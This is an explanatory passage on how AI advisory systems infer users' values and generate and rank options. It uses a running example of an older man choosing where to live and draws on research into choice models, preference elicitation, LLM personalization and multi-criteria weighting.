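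With two options, only the difference in value matters. Tomas's own home is worth 12 points more to him than the flat and 23.5 more than the nursing home. If β is 0.1 per point, he would choose home over the flat 77% of the time and over the nursing home 91% of the time. If β is 0.05, those figures fall to 65% and 76%. The system infers his values by finding the ones that would make his choices likely, so if it sets β too high, it will treat a careless answer as strong evidence.

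The logit model assumes that people's mistakes are random and become more common when two options are close in value. With enough answers, random mistakes largely cancel out. But errors that come from context, habit or a rule of thumb can bias answers in the same direction every time, so asking more questions of the same kind makes the system more confident without making it more accurate.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give an example of how context affects choice. In it, 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. If a third option is added, the London trip without coffee, almost nobody should want it, but it makes the London trip with coffee look good, and that trip's share could rise to 40%. Under the logit model, a new option can only take choices away from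 the others, so no values or β could produce that rise. Researchers have repeatedly observed such effects, including within individuals.

The same thing could happen if the system showed Tomas his own home, the nursing home and a second nursing home that was slightly worse and more expensive. Suppose its response model assumes that someone who puts independence first would choose the better nursing home 10% of the time, and that someone who puts safety first would choose it 90% of the time. Suppose also that the extra option actually raises the 10% to 30%. If the system starts with a 50% probability for each profile and Tomas picks the better nursing home, it will raise the probability of "safety first" to 90% instead of the correct 75%. If he does the same with another set of homes, it will reach 99% instead of the correct 90%.

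Habit can be just as misleading. Tomas was a joiner, and decades in a workshop may have taught him to pick the safer of two options without thinking. His answers would then reflect the caution he learned around saws and reveal little about how he wants to spend his days.

Tomas might also use a rule of thumb to save effort. Under a *lexicographic* rule, a person compares two options on the most important attribute and considers the next attribute only if the options tie. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a buyer who always takes a house with a garage over one without, whatever else the second house offers. If Tomas compared only the safety ratings because they were the easiest to read, the logit model would estimate that he put almost all his weight on safety.

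Pommeranz and colleagues also found signs that some people's preferences can't be described by giving each attribute a separate value. They had 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, search for their favourite and least favourite holidays by changing one feature at a time. For 34% of them, the best and worst holidays shared at least one feature, such as camping. If each feature had its own fixed value, the two holidays should have differed in every feature. Some participants may just have been indifferent to the shared feature or stopped searching early, so the true share of participants with such preferences is probably below 34%.

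### Models that allow for context

De Peuter and colleagues tried to correct the response model, starting from a theory by Andrew Howes of the University of Exeter and others. The theory assumes that people want the best option but can't judge its value precisely. They have a rough impression of each option's overall value and compare the options attribute by attribute, sometimes wrongly. An option that clearly beats another on these comparisons seems more valuable, which explains the effect of the extra London trip. Exact calculations under this theory take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them.

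The resulting model predicted human choices better than the standard logit model on all four datasets tested, which covered hotels, cars, rented properties and the shapes of voting districts. On cars and districts, however, the linear context logit did better still. That model keeps the logit formula but lets the weights shift with the average attributes of the options on display.

The district data allowed a further test, because small groups of participants had separately ranked six sets of districts by how compact they looked. The researchers used each model to infer from people's choices what made a district look compact, then compared the resulting rankings with the groups' rankings. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, the standard model scored 0.162, the linear context logit 0.286 and the new model 0.622. The linear context logit had predicted people's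 choices of district better than the new model, but it recovered their judgments of compactness much less well. A developer who checks only whether a system predicts Tomas's next answer could therefore pick a model that infers his judgments less accurately.

The result comes from only six sets of rankings, and judging how compact a shape is may differ from valuing something like living independently. The good result also depended on specifying in advance which settings were plausible for the new model. In a test closer to an actual conversation, the researchers replayed 25 adaptively chosen questions for each of 75 people who had compared rented properties. After every question except the first, the new model predicted the rest of their choices better than the standard one. The current version works only with a fixed number of options, and it did less well on the car data, perhaps because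 it had too few training examples.

### Preferences formed while answering

In the running example, Tomas's weight on independence is fixed at 0.5, but real people often work out what they want only when a question makes them think about it. In one experiment that Pommeranz and colleagues cite, people who were still deciding came to care more about the strengths of the option they were about to choose and less about those of the option they rejected. Two fair wordings of a question can therefore draw out different answers without either answer being a mistake.

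De Peuter and colleagues note that some researchers have taken context effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences. Newer theories, including the one behind their model, instead explain these effects by assuming that people have stable values but perceive them imperfectly. If those theories are right, users often have definite values for a system to discover. Even so, a man who has never thought about residential care may not yet have a view of how much it matters to him.

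This affects when an inference counts as wrong. Suppose one fair wording gives a weight of 0.5 on independence and another gives 0.4, with the difference going to safety. His own home ranks first either way, because it leads whenever the weight is above about 0.31. An inferred weight of 0.15 is then clearly wrong, since it is far from both answers and reverses the advice. Now suppose the second wording gives 0.25 instead. Under the first answer, choosing the nursing home would have a regret of 23.5 points. Under the second, the nursing home would be the best choice, and staying at home would have a regret of 7.75 points. Regret has no single value here, so a system that recommends either home without mentioning the conflict presents its advice as more certain than the answers justify.

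The answer to a loaded question can't independently confirm what a user values. If Tomas leans towards safety only when the system asks how much nursing he needs, the wording of the question is causing him to lean that way.

### How clarifying questions affect checking

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how asking users questions affects whether they catch a bad interpretation when they read the recommendation. Its 180 participants each did three everyday tasks from a pool of six that included buying earbuds, renting a flat and arranging a group dinner. Each task had three fixed requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to the assistant's response. Of the three responses each participant saw, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

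In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally or have someone else do it. A faulty response would follow the participant's preference for installing it personally but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
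| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Reading time differed by 0.54 standard deviations and overall acceptance by 0.38, both moderate effects. Participants who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more. The difference in how often people named the error could easily be due to chance.

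Acceptance rose by about as much for correct responses as for faulty ones. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, without clearly making them worse at telling good from bad. Some of that willingness was justified, because the responses fit their preferences better, and people asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste. But errors also became harder to spot in the parts of the task that the questions had covered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response when the error was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or may skim a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

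All the planted errors were broken requirements, and the responses always respected the preferences people had just stated, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a misread value. Tomas might quickly object to advice that contradicted what he had said a minute earlier. He might also miss it, because he has no written list of his values to check against, as participants had for the requirements. The participants, aged 19 to 48, didn't have to live with the results, so people may check more carefully when choosing where to live.

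### Checking the interpretation with the person

A system can test an answer by asking about the same tradeoff from the opposite direction. With Tomas, it could use two questions some distance apart:

| Would you accept a higher risk of falling to run your own day? | Would you give up running your own day to lower your risk of falling? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | He puts independence first |
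| No | Yes | He puts safety first |
| Yes | Yes | He may be agreeing with whatever he hears |
| No | No | He may be rejecting whichever change the question proposes |

The last two rows are a reason to find out more before changing any weights. Even a person with settled values will contradict himself 18% of the time if each answer is 90% reliable and slips are independent. A much higher rate across many users suggests a problem with the wording. Developers can check by giving each version of the question to a random half of users, as Pew Research Center often does in its surveys.

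The system should ask an open question before showing any menu. Pew Research Center usually puts open questions early, because people who have just answered related closed questions are much more likely to repeat the ideas in them. The system should also ask for more than one answer. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but a typical opening question often draws out only one. A menu can then prompt Tomas about things he forgot or was reluctant to mention. In *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, patients found it easier to raise problems such as low mood when a form asked about them directly.

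The system should then check its interpretation with him by describing what would follow from it, because a summary in the system's own vocabulary can hide a change of meaning. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, an evaluation of a trial in general practice, describes nurses who asked patients what mattered to them and then often recorded the answers in more medical terms. If the system tells Tomas that safety is important to him, he will probably agree, because it is. But the inferred weights go much further, implying that he would give up 33 points of independence to gain 10 points of safety, when by his true weights he would give up only 4. The system could describe a home where staff decide when he eats and goes to bed, explain how much less likely a serious fall would be, and ask whether he would make that exchange.

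Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason to ask Tomas more than "Is that right?", since a reassuring summary may make him feel understood and check less. Choosing between two homes takes more thought than confirming a sentence. Zheng and colleagues also propose that a system run its own extra checks on the topics it has asked about, where users may be least alert, but they haven't tested this.

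Asking again creates its own problem, because earlier questions change later answers. In a December 2008 poll, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% did when the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance. Tomas may likewise answer a question about independence differently if the system asks it after three questions about falls. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, reviews the unspoken rules that people rely on in conversation. Under ordinary rules, a person who asks the same thing twice wasn't satisfied with the first reply, so Tomas may change his answer just to be helpful.

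Repeating a question once is therefore usually enough. The system should repeat it in the opposite frame, after other topics, and only where the answer could change the recommendation. If his two answers conflict, a third wording may just produce a third answer. The system should keep both answers, along with the wording and order of the questions, and show him the homes that each would favour, since an average would hide the conflict.

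## Generating the options

When Tomas's answers conflict, the system can show him the home each answer favours only if both homes are in the candidate set, the list of options it has generated. No later stage can recommend anything outside this set. Suppose the system assumes that Tomas puts safety first and searches only for places with staff on site. It finds the nursing home (option A) and the assisted-living flat (option B) but misses option C, his own home with visiting carers. Even if later questions reveal his true weights exactly, the best the system can recommend is the flat, which scores 12 points lower than option C on those weights.

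Tomas would see no sign that an option was missing. The list might contain six nursing homes and two flats that differ in price, garden and distance from his daughter, which would seem like plenty of choice. He would notice the omission only if he thought of the missing option himself.

### How an option drops out

A filter is a rule that removes every option that fails it, and it is the simplest way to lose an option. A minimum safety score of 50 would remove Tomas's home, which scores 45. In the additive model, a score of 95 for independence can make up for weak safety, but a filter removes the option regardless of its other scores. Filters suit real limits, such as a budget he can't exceed. They do harm when a system turns a preference into a limit, or keeps a limit after the reason for it has gone. If Tomas's house has stairs and the system still has his September note about avoiding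 them while his knee heals, it could rule out the house the following spring.

Large recommender systems also lose options through retrieval. A detailed ranking model is usually too slow to score millions of items, so a faster step first picks a few hundred for it to score. Many systems do this by turning the user's profile and each item into a list of numbers and retrieving the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. If the profile is wrong, the search retrieves the wrong items. An option can also be missing from the collection being searched. A directory of care homes lists only care homes, so no search of it will return the house where Tomas already lives, whatever the profile.

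When an LLM generates a list of options, any description of the user in the prompt changes how likely each option is to appear. Suppose home care appears in 60% of lists when the prompt contains no profile, but in only 5% when it includes "worries about falling", which may be an unsupported guess. The chance that five separate lists all omit home care is then 1% without the profile and 77% with it. Asking the model to try again is therefore a poor remedy while the profile stays in the prompt.

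An assistant that searches the web may write a query based on its profile of the user, retrieve pages and discard results that seem unsuitable. An option can disappear at any of these steps.

### Measuring the loss

The *narrowing loss* is the true value of the best feasible option minus the true value of the best option generated:

narrowing loss = max V(x) over all feasible options − max V(x) over the candidate set

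V uses the governing person's true weights. The rest of the regret comes from failing to choose the best option on the list. For Tomas, the two parts add up like this:

| Options on the list | Weights used to rank them | Recommendation | Narrowing loss | Loss from the choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | True | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | Inferred | A | 0 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| A and B | True | B | 12 | 0 | 12 |
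| A and B | Inferred | A | 12 | 11.5 | 23.5 |

If the list and the weights are both wrong, fixing only one of them isn't enough. If Tomas's home is added to the list but the weights stay the same, the nursing home still ranks first. Correcting only the weights puts the flat first, because his home is still missing from the list. Adding his home does at least let Tomas see it as an option and object to the ranking.

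A missing option can also make a bad recommendation look safe. In the earlier minimax-regret example, the nursing home's worst-case regret was 23.5 points. It drops to 11.5 if the system compares the nursing home only with the flat, because the calculation then leaves out the option Tomas would miss most.

If a developer gives this stage Tomas's true weights and home care is still missing from the options, perhaps because a rule sends everyone over 75 to the care directory, then option generation is itself a point where wrong inferences about his values enter.

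Nobody can list every feasible option, so the true narrowing loss is at least as large as the measured one. Suppose an alarm and a downstairs bedroom would raise the safety score of Tomas's home from 45 to 60 and lower its cost score from 60 to 50. Its value to him would rise from 74.5 to 76.5, so even the full list of three options would have a narrowing loss of 2 points.

### The aims people forget

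Users can fill such gaps themselves only if they can state what they want. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can do this. Business students listed everything that mattered to them in a decision, then ticked the relevant items on a longer list prepared by the researchers. The researchers counted how many of the ticked aims each student had left off their own list.

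| Decision | Students | Relevant aims | Aims missed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| The same, with aims ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, students left just over half of their aims off their lists. Those choosing internships were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about their lists.

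People may tick aims on a list that they don't much care about, which would inflate these figures, but the importance ratings suggest that this explains only part of the result. On a scale of 1 to 9, students choosing internships gave the aims they had missed an average of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves. An aim that few students had ticked got 4.7, and one that nobody had mentioned, included as an attention check, got 2.9. In the study with the week-long delay, 35% of students had failed to list the aim they later ranked first. All the participants were business students, and the studies counted aims rather than options. But someone who has forgotten an aim is unlikely to notice that an option serving it is missing.

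Ralph Keeney, one of the researchers, had long argued for *value-focused thinking*, in which people work out what they want to achieve before they look at the options. They can then use each aim to think of ways to meet it. If Tomas wants someone to find him quickly after a fall, a nursing home would meet that aim, but so would an alarm, a daily phone call or a neighbour with a key. A system might arrive at the improved version of his own home this way.

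The method helps only if the list of aims is complete. If a system generates options from the values it has inferred, any mistake in those values will carry over into the options, however methodically it works. It should generate options for every aim, including those it has given little weight. Of the three homes, the nursing home does best on safety and closeness to family, and Tomas's own home does best on independence and cost. A search for the best option on each attribute would find both, whatever weights the system had inferred.

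### Examples that draw out preferences

Generating options can also improve the preference model. In *example critiquing*, a system shows a few options, the user says what is wrong with them, and the system adds each criticism to its model and searches again. A user who can't describe an ideal flat may still immediately see that a particular flat is too far from work.

The method breaks down if all the examples are alike. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) describes a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches are probably all standard models of about the same size and weight. The shopper doesn't see that lighter ones exist, so may never mention weight.

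Their answer was to show some options that don't fit the stated preferences best. In *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, Pu, Viappiani and Faltings (2006) call the rule behind this the look-ahead principle, which is to suggest options that could become the best if the user stated one more preference. For example, a student looking for housing has said only that she wants a low rent, but she would also like an unfurnished place less than 10 minutes from the university. Two furnished rooms cost 400 and 500 Swiss francs, and an unfurnished studio five minutes away costs 600.

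The system gives her a 50% chance of having an unstated preference about each of three attributes: type of housing, distance and furniture. It then estimates how likely a preference on each would be to favour the studio over both cheaper rooms. The estimates are 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture, so the chance that at least one hidden preference favours the studio is:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.49

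This is the highest score of the seven places in the example. A studio that costs 700 francs but is only two minutes away scores 0.025, because few possible preferences would make it the best choice. Tomas's own home would be a good suggestion even if the system were confident that he puts safety first, since a preference for independence could make it the best option.

In simulations with nine preferences to discover, look-ahead suggestions uncovered about 87% of the hidden ones, compared with 30% for options at the extremes of an attribute, 18% for a deliberately varied set and 5% for random options. The poor result for extremes is a reason not to rely only on the best option for each attribute when the catalogue is large. But the simulated users stated a preference exactly when the look-ahead principle predicts users will, so the test favoured the method.

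Both papers also report a study of 40 people, mostly students, who searched a catalogue of about 100 real listings. One version of the tool showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Everyone used both versions, then read every listing to find the one they liked best. Among those who started without suggestions, 45% found their favourite with the first version, and 80% had found it after using the second. Among those who started with suggestions, 72% found it with the first version and 67% with the second.

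The fairest comparison is between the first attempts, 45% and 72%, because nobody had yet learned from the other version. With about 20 people in each group, chance could explain some of that gap. People also stated more preferences when they saw suggestions, averaging 5.8 instead of 4.8, but Viappiani and colleagues couldn't confirm that this accounted for the whole gain in accuracy. Both versions showed six listings at a time, so the benefit didn't come from a longer list. The method can only suggest options that are already in the catalogue.

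### How a profile narrows generated advice

LLM assistants can suggest options outside a catalogue, but stored preferences may still restrict what they suggest. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The assistant retrieves a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks. The preference may be accurate, but it doesn't apply to this request.

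The RPEval benchmark gives a model a request and a stored preference. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time. The four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. Newer models may do better. Rates may also differ in real conversations, because a model wrote the benchmark's preferences and requests.

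When the models wrote full answers, they rarely neglected a relevant preference. Much more often, they created what Feng and colleagues call a filter bubble, offering only options that match the preference even though general suggestions would also suit the user. This would happen to Tomas if he asked where he should live and was offered only nursing homes.

One proposal is for the model to consider how someone with a particular intention would have worded the request. Suppose the profile makes the system 80% sure that Tomas wants only nursing homes. Someone who wanted that would probably ask for nursing homes by name, and might ask "Where should I live?" only 20% of the time. Someone open to other options might ask it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, his wording lowers the probability that he wants only nursing homes from 80% to 47%. A method based on this reasoning improved the models'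 accuracy by about 35% and corrected nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

RPEval tests how models use preferences, but it doesn't compare the lists a model produces for different users. Few studies seem to test that directly. The closest is *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), by Jack, Lehman and colleagues at a company called Unusual. They asked two models for recommendations, such as the best customer-management software, and opened each request with one of ten descriptions of the buyer, such as a founder working alone or a purchasing executive at a large firm.

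The overlap between two lists was measured as the number of brands on both divided by the number on either, so identical lists score 1. Repeated requests from the same buyer scored between 0.42 and 0.51, and requests from different buyers scored between 0.22 and 0.35. Changing the buyer reduced the overlap by 0.12 to 0.20 compared with repeating the request for the same buyer. Market leaders tended to stay on the list whoever was asking, while up to 75% of mid-sized brands changed. The 75% figure has no same-buyer comparison, so it includes some changes that would have happened on a repeat anyway. If housing follows the same pattern, a nursing home would appear on most lists, while the inclusion of less familiar arrangements would depend on the user's profile.

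The study can't show how many of the changes were mistakes, because Jack and colleagues had no independent standard of which brands suited whom. A lone founder and a large firm may well need different software.

Evidence from other studies is less direct. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that LLM-based agents make people's choices less distinctive and less diverse, but its agents ranked a supplied list, so it doesn't test how agents generate options. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared whole responses written with and without a user profile. An evaluator that couldn't see the profile preferred the version written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator could see the user's true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%, so the profile did improve the fit, but the evaluator still preferred the version written without it more often. The assistants that shortened their answers most when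 they had a profile also did worst. They may have left out useful options, but the shorter answers may have lost other things instead.

### Asking a model for alternatives

Developers can also use the same technology to widen a decision. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses options to test what users say they want. The user describes a decision, and an LLM generates eight varied options meant to challenge the stated criteria. The user keeps three, the system suggests up to six criteria that might explain the selection, and the user edits those criteria before the next round.

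The researchers tried the tool with 11 people facing important decisions. Some had described a choice between two options and were surprised to see workable ones in between. They were also quick to reject options that didn't fit their circumstances. The pilot had no comparison group and didn't follow up on the decisions, so it can't show that anyone chose better.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied how people respond to such additions. They took 307 dilemmas with two options each and added a compromise and an alternative that changed the terms of the problem. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Framing a decision as a choice between two options can therefore hide what many people would prefer. Evaluators generally preferred the LLM-written additions to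 the human-written ones, though better-structured additions tended to be less practical.

A compromise isn't always an improvement. For Tomas, the flat is the obvious compromise between a nursing home and his own house, but choosing it would lose him 12 points. A system that lists only the nursing home and compromises would miss his best option.

A model's preference for its own list is also weak evidence that the list is good. The 15 LLMs that Choi and colleagues tested chose an addition 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. The human and GPT-5 additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the difference. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found a related pattern with city names that an LLM had invented in groups, such as names based on the seasons.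 When models compared the names in pairs, their choices were related to the positions of each name and its group in the original list.

The user's own ideas matter too. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 486 people were asked for new uses for car sensors. Quality improved both when an LLM rewrote people's ideas and when it asked questions that helped people develop them, but rewriting made the ideas more alike, while questioning preserved their variety. A second experiment, with 640 people, supported these results. The study measured variety across participants, so its findings apply more directly to an assistant steering thousands of users towards the same few options than to gaps in one person's list, but they are still a reason to ask Tomas what he has considered before showing him anything.

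### The case for a short list

Narrowing is also useful. Bond and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given more than a few alternatives tended to consider only some of them. If Tomas receives 40 options, he may read the first five and ignore the rest, so the system would still narrow his choice, but by accident. Reading all 40 at five minutes each would take him more than three hours, and many would be places he couldn't afford or wouldn't consider.

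But a short list can still cover very different values. Suppose the system has room for two options and doesn't know whether Tomas puts safety or independence first:

| List | Narrowing loss if he puts safety first | Narrowing loss if he puts independence first |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing home and flat | 0 | 12 |
| Nursing home and own home | 0 | 0 |
| Flat and own home | 12.25 | 0 |

With closeness to family weighted at 0.2 and cost at 0.1, either the nursing home or his own home is always best, however the remaining weight is divided between independence and safety. Those two options are therefore enough for a man who can choose for himself. The flat is never best, though its score stays close. It was the cautious choice when the system had to decide without knowing his weights, and it may be worth including as a third option if he is unsure of his own values.

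The system should therefore search widely, remove only the impossible options and choose a shortlist that suits different plausible values. It shouldn't simply pick the options that rank highest on its current estimate of Tomas's values, because he would spend as long reading about six similar nursing homes as about six different arrangements and learn much less.

### Checking for what is missing

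A developer can test for narrowing by generating the options under different assumptions about the user's values. For Tomas, some runs use the inferred profile, some leave his values out, and some use an opposed profile that puts independence first. All of them should keep the facts that limit his choice, such as his budget and his town, so that any difference comes from the assumed values. The runs without values aren't enough, because the model then uses its defaults, which match some people better than others.

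One run of each would be misleading. The lists that Jack and colleagues collected overlapped only partly even when the buyer stayed the same, so two lists will differ whether or not the profile matters. The developer should pool several runs and count kinds of option, since ten nursing homes add little to one. The results of ten runs for each profile might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Kind of option | Inferred profile | No values given | Opposed profile |
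|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Assisted-living flat | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Own home with visiting carers | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Own home shared with a lodger who helps | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The original list leaves out both ways of staying at home because of the inferred profile. To see whether this matters, the system can score the pooled options under each plausible profile and calculate the list's narrowing loss. For a list containing only the nursing home and the flat, the loss is zero if Tomas puts safety first and at least 12 points if he puts independence first, so the developer can see that the list is risky without knowing which profile is true.

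Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, automated a similar check for open-ended questions. Their system sets out the assumptions that separate possible answers, checks that the choices under each assumption are distinct, and adds any that are missing. The 15 people who tried it reported that it helped them explore more answers. Experts helped adapt the system to each subject, which would be harder to arrange for every decision people bring to a general assistant.

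Comparing lists won't explain why an option disappeared, so the system should also record each removal and the reason for it:

| Option removed | Rule | Source of the rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nursing homes | Above his budget | Tomas stated it | Leave them out, but tell him |
| His own house | No stairs | His September note about his knee | Ask whether it still applies |
| His own house | Safety score below 50 | Inferred from one question about grab rails | Restore the house |

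The system should ask Tomas what is missing before it ranks anything, because once he sees a ranking, he may take the list as complete. The wording of the question is likely to matter. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tried several ways to help people think of more aims. People listed more, without a drop in quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers warned them that important aims were missing and challenged them to do better. Examples of aims helped less, and so did the challenge without the warning.

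The system could therefore tell Tomas that the list has probably left out something important to him, and ask him to think about his daily routine, his health, the people he sees and his money. If he mentions his allotment, it can search again for arrangements that keep him within walking distance of it.

All of these checks can miss an option that the model doesn't produce for any profile and Tomas doesn't think of. For example, a local scheme that pays for adapting older people's homes may be too obscure for the model to mention and unknown to Tomas. For a decision as large as moving house, the system should suggest that he also show the list to someone who knows what is available locally.

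## Weighing tradeoffs and ranking the options

Even if the list includes Tomas's own home, the system can give bad advice by ranking the options in the wrong order. The additive value model combines each home's scores using weights that are supposed to reflect how much each attribute matters to Tomas. But a weight has no meaning until someone defines what the best and worst scores stand for.

### What a weight means

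In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value tradeoff as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. In the additive model, the ratio of the two objectives' weights gives this amount, so the inferred weights imply that Tomas would give up 33 points of independence to gain 10 of safety.

A point is a hundredth of the distance between the worst and best levels on a scale, so changing those levels changes the tradeoff. Suppose a cost score of 0 means £1,500 a week and 100 means £500. The nursing home then costs £1,100 and Tomas's own home, with visiting carers, costs £900. If cost has a weight of 0.1, the full £1,000 range is worth 10 points of overall value, so the £200 difference between the two homes is worth 2.

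Suppose a developer resets the scale so that the most expensive home on the list scores 0 and the cheapest scores 100, but leaves the weight at 0.1. The same £200 is now worth 10 points, although Tomas hasn't said anything new about money. To keep the original tradeoff, the developer has to multiply the weight by the new range divided by the old one, which gives 0.1 × 200/1,000 = 0.02. After adjusting every weight this way, the developer rescales them to add up to 1.

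Skipping this correction can change the recommendation. Suppose a neighbour of Tomas's faces the same three options and weights independence at 0.35, safety at 0.3, closeness to family at 0.25 and cost at 0.1. On the original scales, his own home scores 67.75, the flat 62.75 and the nursing home 62. If the developer stretches all four scales so that the listed options run from 0 to 100 on each, but keeps the weights, the nursing home moves from last to first with 55, ahead of his own home at 51.25 and the flat at 44. This happens because the options span 75 points on independence and only 40 on closeness, but stretching makes both ranges 100.

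*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives a starker example, in which a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If each scale is stretched to fit the range among these cars and the weights aren't corrected for it, the cheapest car scores 7.0 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 0.3. The buyer would save $200 but get a car with worse fuel economy, performance and style.

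An assistant that asks Tomas to rate the importance of cost from 1 to 10 risks the same mistake, because neither of them has said which difference in cost he is rating.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting ties each criterion's weight to a stated range. The UK government's guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), explains why with the example of a family choosing a car. Safety may matter enormously to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

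Tomas would first imagine a home at the bottom of all four scales. The system asks which attribute he would move from its worst level to its best if he could change only one. He picks independence, so that swing gets 100 points, and he scores the other swings relative to it. If he gives 40 to safety, 40 to closeness and 20 to cost, the total is 200, and dividing each score by 200 gives his true weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

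People find it hard to adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on this. The range made no difference when people rated importance directly. When they used swing weights or judged explicit tradeoffs, they adjusted their weights, but by less than they should have. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount, Monat reports 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for tradeoffs. One drawback of the tradeoff method was that it gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

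An adjustment of 0.62 wouldn't rescue Monat's car buyer. The cheapest car would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat's remedy is to let people name the prices they would consider excellent and terrible, score the cars between those extremes, and use ordinary importance ratings as weights. He tried this with 42 students and staff at his university, using three cars of the same kind. His method ranked the best car first for all 42 people, and swing weights did so for 41. But swing weights ranked the worst car above the middle one for six people, while his method did so for none. The middle car cost only $100 more than the worst and was at least as good on everything else.

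He had chosen cases where swing weighting was likely to work poorly. The personal scales also bring back some of the vagueness. The prices people called terrible ranged from $22,000, less than any car in the test cost, to $60,000, so two people who rate price as equally important could be making very different tradeoffs. It is safer for an assistant to state both ends of each range, ask how much the change between them matters, and then test the resulting weights on a concrete choice.

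### Different mistakes behind the same ranking

Wrong weights are only one possible reason the nursing home ranks first. In the running example, putting in Tomas's true weights fixes the ranking because the attributes, scores and limits are all correct. Changing the weights would not remove an error in any of those.

Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose the inferred weights were right about the four attributes, but Tomas also cares about keeping his allotment. His own home scores 100 on this, the flat 50 and the nursing home 0. If the other weights shrink in proportion to make room for the allotment, his own home overtakes the nursing home once the allotment has more than about 0.16 of the total weight. Changing the original four weights would not reveal this.

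Leaving out a criterion can greatly change a ranking. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, reanalysed the scores that the Automobile Club of Southern California gave to 24 cars on 11 attributes. The club at first left out price, and a Volvo came top. When the club divided each car's price by its points, the Volvo fell to 20th and a Volkswagen Rabbit rose from joint 12th to first. Bond and colleagues cite research that found firms often use too few criteria when they compare strategies, and that a wider set leads to better decisions.

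A weighted sum also cannot enforce a hard limit. Suppose Tomas can pay at most £1,000 a week, so he cannot afford the nursing home at £1,100. Even if the system cut the home's cost score to zero, its total under the inferred weights would fall only from 77 to 73, still well ahead of the flat. The UK guide therefore removes options that miss a minimum standard before weighting begins, and the Automobile Club did the same with its cars.

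The reverse mistake, treating a preference as a limit, can remove Tomas's own home from the list. If he says he would like someone in the building at night, the system can ask whether anything would make up for not having that. He was stating a preference if he would do without a night carer to keep his house. His budget is a limit if no advantage could make £1,100 affordable.

The hardest mistake to spot is treating a proxy, a measurable stand-in, as the thing the person cares about. Proxies are often unavoidable. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, points out that a university wants to admit graduate students who will flourish in their profession, but it can't measure that, so it uses test scores, grades and recommendation letters.

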